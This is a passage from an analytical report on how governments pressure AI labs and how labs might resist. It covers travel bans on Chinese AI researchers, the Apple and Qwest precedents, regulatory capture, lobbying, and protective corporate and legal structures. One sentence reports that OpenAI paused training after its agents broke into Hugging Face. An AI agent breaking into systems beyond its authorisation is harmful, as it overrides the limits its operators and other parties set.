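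Meta came closest to resisting. The American Bazaar's *China bars co-founders of AI company Manus from leaving country* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the sale "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". By June Meta was closing down Manus within the company, and the founders were reportedly trying to raise $1 billion to buy the business back. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told some users it would delete data created since the day of Meta's purchase, citing unspecified "regulatory requirements". By September the founders were running an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). No published report has established whether Xiao and Ji may now leave China.

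DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, came under similar controls in 2025, although it had not tried to leave. Its researchers had to hand in their passports, and officials in its home province, Zhejiang, began screening investors before they could meet its managers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the travel rule. This uncertainty is useful to a government, because when an employer collects the passports, there is no official order to challenge.

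By May 2026 the controls had spread, and people doing advanced AI work at DeepSeek and the technology company Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The restrictions affected start-up founders, researchers and executives, but Bloomberg's sources did not say how many, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the practice as informal. China has long held the passports of some academics and managers of state companies, so the main change is that travel controls now apply to private AI firms.

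None of these Chinese firms is known to have publicly refused a government demand. One tried to leave by moving to Singapore and selling itself to Meta, but the government reversed this. No report shows Beijing withholding a model approval or chip licence to punish a lab for refusing. A lab punished this way would have little to gain by complaining, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such punishment hasn't happened.

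### The four cases compared

| | Demand | Lever | Firm's outside option | State's alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple, 2016** | Write software to help open an iPhone | Court order | Very strong: sales to private customers | A vendor that could open the phone | The FBI dropped the case, with no ruling on the order |
| **Qwest, 2001** | Unknown in February; reportedly phone records later that year | NSA contracts, by Nacchio's account | Strong: a large private phone business | Other contractors and phone companies | Qwest refused and did not win Groundbreaker; the reason is unproven |
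| **SpaceX, 2025** | None; Trump objected to Musk's attacks | Threat to about $22 billion of contracts | Fairly strong: private launches and satellite internet | None for most of the work | SpaceX kept most of its contracts |
| **Chinese AI firms, 2025–26** | Reverse Manus's sale; keep researchers in China | Travel bans, investment and export rules | Weak: moving to Singapore did not protect Manus | Not needed, because the state could prevent the loss | Manus became independent again; travel controls spread |

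The Apple and SpaceX cases suggest that the state's alternatives matter as much as the firm's. They also show that a good alternative can either end a dispute or make it easier for the state to punish the firm. The FBI no longer needed its order against Apple once it could open the phone without the company's help. In the Pentagon's case, being able to work without Claude meant it could exclude Anthropic with little harm to itself. A substitute removes officials' reason to press a company when they need one particular result, but it lets them press harder when they want to establish who makes the rules.

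The comparison also fits the idea from power-dependence theory that a party with more to lose gives way sooner. It can't prove that idea, because the companies also differed in legal protection. Apple could appeal to independent judges, while Manus's founders had no comparable protection against a travel ban. An American start-up with almost no money might therefore have sued where a Chinese lab with Apple's sales stayed quiet. The demands also differ too much for a fair test, since one company refused to write code while another company's owner had only annoyed the president.

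Four cases would be too few to estimate how often refusal succeeds, even if they all came from one country. They are also famous, and disputes become famous partly because of how they went.

### Unseen refusals and quiet compliance

Before 2015, Apple regularly obeyed court orders to extract data from locked iPhones running older software, and many of those orders were never published, according to the US Department of Justice. Apple began to object only when a judge in New York asked whether the All Writs Act allowed such orders. Its public record in 2014 therefore showed no refusals and left out most of its compliance.

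The phone companies' part in the NSA's programme stayed secret for longer. CBS News quoted Nacchio's lawyer as saying that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth agreed to the request that Qwest refused. The public heard about this through a leak in 2006, more than four years later. Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over the records, and USA Today later said it could not confirm that they had contracted to do so. It therefore remained unclear which companies had complied.

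British law can make this kind of secrecy compulsory. A technical capability notice orders a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the government does not publish these notices and that companies must not discuss the ones they receive. Revealing one can be a crime, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*.

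Apple received such a notice in January 2025, which became public only because someone leaked it. The notice required access to data that customers had stored under Advanced Data Protection, an optional form of encryption that Apple can't unlock. In February, Apple withdrew the feature from users in the UK rather than build the access or openly defy the order. Computer Weekly reported that critics said this left British users more exposed to attack, and that the Home Office asked the tribunal hearing Apple's challenge to keep the hearing's existence secret.

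Apple then got help from American pressure that few companies could expect. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case that October because of a "change in circumstances", as Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit. But in August 2026 the tribunal notified campaign groups of a second complaint by Apple, according to Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties organisation that had joined the first challenge.

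Secrecy can make refusing a government demand look much riskier than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government makes 100 private demands and companies refuse 30. Officials punish 10 of the refusals and drop the other 20 demands. If the public learns of every punishment but only 2 of the dropped demands, it sees 12 refusals, 10 of them punished. Refusing then seems to bring punishment 83% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

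The error can also go the other way. If nobody can prove that a company was punished for refusing, the public record will suggest that the refusal had no consequences. Nacchio's story might be an example, or it might just be the excuse of an executive who needed one. A lab deciding how to answer a private demand has to guess at these hidden cases, while the government knows how its earlier demands ended.

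## Regulatory capture and strategic industries: who gains influence over whom

Companies also put pressure on governments. Anthropic and OpenAI spent record sums on federal lobbying in 2026, and by November both were asking for limits on what frontier labs may build. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Other writers think the state has more influence over the companies than they have over it, because it treats AI as a strategic industry that it supports and steers for the sake of national power.

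### Why industries ask for regulation

Most modern work on capture starts from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and mostly benefit from it. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Firms win these favours because each has far more at stake than any voter. If a rule takes $1 from each of 100 million consumers and gives $20 million to each of five firms, only the firms will hire lobbyists.

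Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers relied on lorries, and lower limits where lorries competed most directly with railways.

Sam Peltzman asked why industries don't get everything they want. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a politician sets a price to win as much support as possible. Support M falls as the price p rises, because voters pay it, and grows with the industry's profit π. The politician stops raising the price when the support lost from voters equals the support gained from firms:

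**−M_p = M_π × dπ/dp**

Here M_p is the change in support from a slightly higher price, and M_π is the change from slightly higher profit. At the price a monopolist would choose, a small rise adds nothing to profit but still loses votes, so the politician chooses a lower price.

Suppose a product costs $2 to make and the industry's profit is (p − 2) × (10 − p). A monopolist would charge $6 and earn 16. If each dollar above cost loses the politician 4 units of support, the politician's best price is $4 and profit is 12. If voters get angrier and each dollar loses the politician 6 units, the price falls to $3 and profit to 7.

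Stigler's theory predicts that AI labs will ask for rules that keep rivals out, and Peltzman's predicts that they will get less of what they ask for as the public turns against them. Applying either theory requires a way to distinguish capture from a rule that an industry happens to like. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and plausibly caused much of it. The test also covers an industry that gets rules weakened or blocked, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

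*AI safety and regulatory capture*, a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, defines capture as organisations using power over regulation to "unjustly enrich themselves". The word "unjustly" matters because a lab could profit from a rule that also protects the public.

### What the labs have spent

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million from Meta. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

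OpenAI and Anthropic's combined lobbying spending rose to $3.17 million in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In the third quarter, the two labs and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

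These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, less than half an hour's sales. Lobbying spending is also an ambiguous sign of influence, since a company lobbies harder when it's in trouble. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls were among its main lobbying subjects in the quarter when the Commerce Department restricted its models, so some of the increase probably reflects the government's power over Anthropic rather than the reverse.

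Election spending is larger. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a political committee, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The committee gave $3 million to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher after attacks from Leading the Future, a committee that the Post links to OpenAI.

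Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donations contradict that, but the New York result shows that a lab can spend heavily on an election and still lose to other AI money.

### David Sacks's charge and the reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, first accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

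Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, after Amodei had published proposals for a frontier AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its principles include risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. Sacks replied that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

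The arithmetic behind the objection is correct. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant would not survive a $20 million compliance bill either, so the exemptions are the better answer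 to the charge.

The dispute is therefore largely about where the exemption should end. In October Sacks had conceded that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft treated a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (floating-point operations). Training the leading models takes about 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

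That gap makes the threshold look too low, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, in one to four years a developer could match today's frontier with 10²⁵ operations. A low threshold would then cover models as capable as the ones that worry people now, but also many more start-ups, as Sacks fears.

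Exempting small firms doesn't remove every suspicion of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it. If every leading lab had to slow down equally, the leader would stay ahead. Sacks's position also has a commercial side, since venture capitalists own shares in the kind of start-ups that light regulation helps.

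### Applying the capture test

| Part of the test | Labs using safety rules against rivals | Industry blocking safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the public interest | Contested: depends on how dangerous smaller models are | Contested: depends on whether the blocked rules would have reduced harm |
| Policy moved towards industry | Not yet: Congress has passed no such law | Partly: Trump rejected a more ambitious executive order in May and signed a milder one in June |
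| Industry meant it and caused it | Anthropic drafted a bill and funded candidates | Sacks reportedly raised concerns about the May order; AI money helped defeat Bores |

The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic fails for now because no one can point to a captured policy, so critics can allege at most an attempt. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

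Politics in autumn 2026 looked more like Peltzman's model than Stigler's. The labs were spending more than ever, yet *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that politicians had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". But labs that disagree about regulation may also have cancelled out each other's influence, which would leave Congress inactive even if the public didn't care.

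The case for corrosive capture is somewhat stronger, because a policy did change. Proving it would require evidence that industry pressure, rather than Trump's own dislike of regulation, changed the May order, and that the original would have protected the public better.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business initiates such regulations itself. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers laws as well as the agencies that apply them, so a law that a lab drafted could still count as capture. Carney's objection applies better to the voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House on 29 September, because there is no regulator to capture when companies promise to police themselves.

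### Dependence and sunk capital

Scholars of strategic industries study what each side can do to the other. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explained how Nazi Germany gained influence over south-eastern Europe by trading with it. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. Either country could have stopped the trade, but losing it would have devastated only Bulgaria. Bulgarian exporters also had reason to urge their government to stay on good terms with Berlin.

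If Hirschman is right, a lab will comply when the government can cut off something the lab can't replace, and refuse otherwise. In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon over a contract worth about a day's sales, but obeyed the Commerce Department within hours when an export order put all its foreign sales of two models at risk. Only the export order was legally binding, though, so dependence explains only part of the difference.

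Governments can be dependent too. Partly because of the June order, Britain has begun assessing what it would lose without access to American frontier models, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites.

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described how bargaining power between multinational companies and host governments shifts over time. Governments in poorer countries, for example, offered generous terms to attract companies to mine copper or pump oil, then raised taxes or demanded a share once the companies had invested. Scholars call this form of hold-up the obsolescing bargain, and it predicts that governments' leverage over AI labs will grow as data centres are built.

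The cases so far offer little support for Vernon's argument. Saline Township won its payments before construction, and no report shows it demanding more since. In Mississippi, xAI installed its turbines first, and officials then defended them. The federal halt to Empire Wind fits the argument well, but it involved a wind farm rather than an AI site. Many of the largest AI sites are unfinished, so a fair test is a few years away.

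Vernon also noticed that companies kept their bargaining power when the host country needed the new technology they continued to bring. Data centre operators may be in this position, because their chips become outdated within a few years and the host wants the next generation. Suppose a lab would lose $4 billion by abandoning a site on opening day, and that this loss shrinks evenly to zero over ten years. An official could extract up to $4 billion at opening but only up to $2 billion five years later. In this example, the official's leverage is greatest when the site opens and then declines unless the lab keeps investing there.

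### Growth, consent and coordination

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in politics because executives decide how many people to hire and what to build. A government can forbid a company to do something but can't easily order it to invest, so officials who want growth have to offer inducements. They are therefore likely to hesitate to hurt a firm that growth depends on.

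The events of 2026 appear at first to contradict this. In July 2025, Trump called the AI industry a "beautiful baby" that the country had to help grow (quoted in Chen). Seven months later, his administration cut off one of the industry's leading companies, and in June 2026 it took that company's best models off the market.

Growth probably depended on the industry more than on Anthropic, though, since rivals could have served its customers and rented its data centres. Lindblom's prediction fits the industry as a whole better. The same administration kept trying to speed up data centre construction and went to court to protect xAI's power supply. Local governments have been more willing to impose moratoria, perhaps because their residents live with the noise while much of the growth happens elsewhere.

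Richard Samuels found a more cooperative relationship in his study of Japan's coal, oil and electricity industries, *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987). The ministries rarely owned energy companies or told them what to do. Firms accepted the state's jurisdiction over their markets in return for keeping much of the control, an arrangement Samuels called reciprocal consent. AI labs that followed this pattern would accept official oversight as long as they kept control of their products.

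The June dispute seems to have ended in an exchange. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models, and the Commerce Department let it sell the current ones again. The Pentagon negotiations broke down because both sides wanted control over how the military could use Claude.

*Embedded Autonomy* (Peter Evans, 1995) compares how South Korea, Brazil and India built up their computer industries. States did best when officials had close ties to companies but also belonged to a professional bureaucracy independent enough to refuse them. Without that independence, close ties lead to capture. Officials also need the ties, because otherwise they don't know enough to steer an industry. By this reasoning, a government with close ties to AI labs but poor coordination will produce favours and sudden reversals instead of steady policy.

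The US government in 2026 fits this description well. NASA dropped Anthropic's services and within weeks began deploying Mythos. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide order without interagency review and withdrew it 18 days later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation came closest to Evans's ideal, since its researchers know the labs and can test their models, but they gave their favourable view of Fable's safeguards only after the order. Some of these reversals could have been sensible responses to new information, so they are weaker evidence than a long record of inconsistent decisions would be.

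Evans also warned that success could undermine the state, because companies that grow strong with official help need less of it and become harder to direct.

### Is the state steering the industry or losing control of it?

In a brief, Chen argues that Trump's AI policy, commonly described as deregulation, is a form of market coordination. The government opens foreign markets, buys shares and "derisks" data centres, which means making investors' returns more certain. Chen observes that the industry has no shortage of private capital, so this help sustains investment rather than creating it. Chen objects to the purpose this power serves and wants later governments to redirect it towards workers.

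Barnett, who fears that governments could lose the power to restrain AI, examines a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose that option. Most are technical, such as chips spreading to places that nobody tracks. Two of the political ones, companies' influence and society's dependence on AI, reinforce each other, because dependence adds to companies' influence, which in turn makes dependence a bigger obstacle.

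Both could be right, because a government can direct one company more easily than it can restrain all of them. One that can switch off Anthropic's models for 18 days may still be unable to hold the whole industry back for a year.

The AI Now Institute argues that large technology firms protect themselves by tying their futures to a national strategy of dominance and public investment. If so, loans and export deals might show that companies are steering the state, which makes Chen's evidence harder to interpret. Who asked for each measure is one clue to who has influence, though a company and a government can want the same thing.

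A better test is a rule that leading labs oppose and that would slow the boom. If a government imposed one on the whole industry and kept it in place through an economic downturn or an election, that would support Chen's view that the state is in charge. If officials repeatedly announced such rules and then backed down when businesses complained, Barnett's worry would look justified. Fable had been on the market for three days when the Commerce Department stopped it. If officials dropped a similar order within hours, and hospitals and agencies had been using the model for two years, dependence on the model would be the likely reason.

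Nothing in 2026 quite provided this test. The June order applied to one company, and the labs themselves chose the known pauses in training. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and according to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic had a six-week delay. A law passed at the labs' request wouldn't settle the question either, because it wouldn't show what happens when they object.

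### Should a lab be able to refuse?

People also disagree about whether governments or AI labs should have the upper hand. One side holds that elected officials should set the limits on military and surveillance uses of AI, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei, and a lab whose values they like now could later change owners. Karpf, who wants AI companies under tighter control, also objects to entrusting Amodei with so much power.

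A right to refuse would also protect companies with worse reasons than Anthropic's, so anyone who defends its refusal needs to explain how it differed from Musk's brief threat to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft. A reasonable answer is that Anthropic stated its limits in the contract and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, whereas Musk threatened to withdraw a service that NASA couldn't replace. On that view, a company may choose what it sells but should not use a customer's dependence to win an unrelated dispute.

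The democratic argument is also stronger for laws than for the Pentagon's demand. An appointed secretary required "any lawful use" clauses in a memorandum, and Congress never voted to require them. However, Congress had given the department wide freedom over its contracts, and voters had elected the president who appointed the secretary.

Supporters of a supplier's right to refuse see it as a check on officials. Surveillance programmes are often secret, and, as Anthropic argued, the law may lag behind what AI can do. A supplier's staff can sometimes see the problem before the public does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took this position during the dispute, writing that if Congress would not act, companies like Anthropic had to be free to step in "without facing retribution".

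A company's refusal seems to restrain officials mainly through publicity, at least when they have other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting frontier models, because other labs signed. But it did make the terms public, and after the backlash OpenAI obtained stricter wording on purchased data about Americans. Qwest's reported refusal to hand over phone records had no such effect while it stayed secret.

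In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomed Judge Lin's decision but said it did little about the bigger problem that Congress has left people's privacy to "the whims of private companies". EFF objects to the government and companies setting the limits of surveillance in closed-door contract talks, whichever side comes out ahead. It wants Congress to write privacy protections into law.

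This is the most persuasive of the three positions, since a law would bind every lab and every future secretary. But Congress might authorise the surveillance that EFF opposes, and then a company's refusal would again be the only limit. Even a good law works only if someone notices when officials break it. On a classified network, the only ones able to notice may be the officials themselves and, if its contract lets it look, the company that supplied the model.

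## Arrangements that would protect a lab's safety commitments

A law limiting surveillance or autonomous weapons would spare labs much of this pressure, but labs don't control whether one passes. They can arrange their business so that a dispute with the government does less damage, and make their own promises harder to break. Other protections need legislation, and some of these would give the government new powers over labs.

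### Customers, suppliers, sites and cash

A lab that keeps its government business small gives the government less power over it as a customer. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because the contract was worth about a day's sales. The contract's small size gave Anthropic no protection in June, when the Commerce Department's export order stopped sales to private customers. Limiting government business can also reduce safety, because a lab with no military customers has little say in how armed forces use AI, and the work goes to suppliers with looser terms.

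Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to halt a lab's work. By the time Anthropic first filed to go public, it had secured gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and was renting a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations, according to Particle News. The main drawback is the engineering needed to make the lab's models run well on different kinds of chips.

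Having several suppliers protects a lab less than it would if they didn't all depend on the same government. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting a lab off. The chance that all three do so is 0.1% if they decide independently, but close to 10% if they all respond to the same call from Washington. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon, and Musk's company supplies it with Grok. Masnick (2026) also stresses Amazon's role in triggering the June export order.

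Building in several states limits what any one permitting office can demand, since the lab can expand elsewhere while it sues. This requires duplicate staff and grid connections, and sometimes means accepting a worse site. Building abroad replaces dependence on American permits with dependence on export licences and a host country. Location made no difference to the June order, which covered the models wherever their servers were.

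Cash is the most general protection because it gives a lab time to withstand any form of government pressure. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. At the third-quarter rate, that would cover more than seven quarters of operating costs with no sales. The real figure is lower because the company's computing commitments are growing. Holding cash for a dispute also leaves less for training models. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised its profile with investors and created another vulnerability, since a single post by an official can now cost thousands of shareholders money.

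### Giving up the ability to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why negotiators can gain by making themselves unable to give way. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet does better to take $16,000 than to lose the sale.

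A lab can do something similar by ensuring that a concession would hurt it. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. People who came for a commitment may leave if the company drops it, and officials can see that. Amodei's public refusal on 26 February worked the same way, since reversing it would have damaged his credibility with staff and customers.

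Schelling also warned that two parties who both bind themselves can end up with no deal. Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" had bound the Pentagon in much the same way. A commitment gives a lab little bargaining power when the other side loses little by walking away. The Pentagon already had an agreement with xAI and reached one with OpenAI within hours.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

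Anthropic's corporate structure makes it harder for investors to force a concession. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who turn down a profitable contract therefore have a better defence if shareholders sue.

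The duty does much less to make directors refuse. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Judges also give directors wide discretion, so Anthropic's board could probably have justified either signing or rejecting the Pentagon's terms.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and a special class of shares generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Another class of shares carries no votes, and most of its holders are strategic business partners. A cloud company with these shares that wants Anthropic to settle with Washington therefore can't use them to elect directors who would. On most other matters, a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries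 50.1% of the votes.

The Trust would help Amodei most if he could truthfully tell an official that the trustees wouldn't let him concede. But Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a good governance body than a safety body. The founders' need for employee support offers some protection, since Anthropic's staff would probably resist giving up a safety commitment under pressure. The arrangement puts ordinary shareholders at a disadvantage, because they can do little if the founders choose badly. Officials can also see from the structure that the seven founders are the people to persuade.

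### Commitments that labs have loosened

Published policies are easier to change than share structures, and labs have changed several.

| Lab | Earlier commitment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policy banned military and warfare uses | It removed the ban in January 2024 |
| Google | Its 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | It removed these limits in February 2025 |
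| OpenAI | Its safety framework set requirements for high-risk models | In April 2025 it said it might relax them if a rival released such a model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | Its 2023 policy promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities | It dropped that promise in February 2026 |

No public evidence shows that a government demanded any of these changes. Competition explains most of them at least as well as government pressure does, and OpenAI's 2025 revision refers to rivals. But the first two changes removed an obstacle to the classified deals that both companies later signed.

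Parallax, an anonymous blog, contrasts Anthropic's promise to pause, which depended on a judgement about risk and failed, with its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were flat prohibitions and survived a real test. Flat prohibitions probably are harder to reinterpret under pressure, but the commitments also differed in what Anthropic stood to lose by keeping them. Pausing while competitors continued could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, whereas the Pentagon contract was a small part of its business, although the threatened penalties were much larger. Anthropic had also given up most of its other contractual restrictions before February.

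Anthropic has since tried smaller promises that it can keep on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down much further unless the whole industry does.

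### Joint commitments and antitrust

If all the leading labs kept the same limits, the government couldn't replace one that refused. This would remove the temptation to accept first, which the two-lab game describes. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that major developers backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. A binding pact would be riskier, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade.

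The closest precedent is discouraging for labs. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had jointly refused to take cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though the clients might have benefited. Safety is not a general excuse either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected an argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

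Labs that jointly refused to sell AI for mass surveillance would have a better case than the lawyers, since they wouldn't be seeking higher prices. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants. But those boycotters were customers with a political cause, not competitors in the same market, so a lab would take a large risk by relying on that case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, so a pact against the administration's terms would also give the administration another way to pressure the labs.

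Under antitrust law, each lab can safely announce its own limits, and labs can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already offers an antitrust defence for some government-approved voluntary agreements between companies. That defence could help labs agree to slow down with official support, but it wouldn't protect a joint refusal of an official demand.

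### Safety duties a lab can cite

A legal duty can be a better commitment than a promise because the lab can't release itself from it. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with sales of $68 billion a year could be fined about $2 billion, which gives it a good reason to refuse an official who wants a model released before testing is finished.

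However, the Act would not have helped Anthropic in February, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Some of its duties can also be read in more than one way. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a definition of reportable incidents, which fits AI systems better than the models inside them, should be read in light of the law's purpose. An official who wants a lab to stay quiet could argue for the literal reading.

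California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for a lab to secretly give in to government demands. But a lab may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could override it through the terms of the contract it asks a lab to sign.

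New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In June Amodei listed both state laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, among the measures Anthropic had backed. These duties require labs to do paperwork and give up some secrecy. In a dispute, they help a lab most when no federal contract is involved, because the president then can't waive them to get a deal.

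Congress could take that protection away by overriding state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that supporters of a ban on state rules will probably have to offer some substantive federal regulation in return. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states can go further in most areas. Labs would then have stronger duties to cite when refusing government demands, but more authorities could make demands of them.

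### Narrower procurement and export powers

Congress could amend Section 4713, the supply chain law that still keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon work, to cover only hostile or concealed acts. That would protect a supplier that states its restrictions openly in a contract. Requiring a hearing before exclusion, except in a certified emergency, would let the supplier correct factual mistakes in time. These changes would constrain officials who distrust a supplier for good reasons but can't prove that it is hiding anything. They could still stop buying from it, but would find it harder to keep its product out of subcontractors' work.

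For export controls, Mayer Brown suggests a published alternative to the private letter that stopped Fable and Mythos. The Commerce Department has a holding category, 0Y521, for sensitive technologies that its ordinary control list doesn't yet cover, and used it in January 2020 for software that automates satellite image analysis. A rule of this kind would describe the technical features that worry the government, so every lab whose model had them would know the rule applied to it.

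A public rule would also make it harder to single out one company. The Cato Institute observed that if Mythos's hacking abilities justified the June order, officials should have been sending letters to other labs with similar models. But a rule aimed at one risky model could also restrict several safe ones, and it takes time to write. For urgent cases, Congress could let a letter take effect at once but expire within days unless officials produced a technical finding and a judge agreed to extend it. A hypothetical lab that loses about $66 million a day when its best models are offline would lose about $0.2 billion in a three-day halt, compared with $1.2 billion in an 18-day one.

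The main export bill of 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, would not add such limits. A lab could now argue in court that it is unclear whether export controls cover remote use. The bill would remove that argument without giving the lab notice or a faster hearing.

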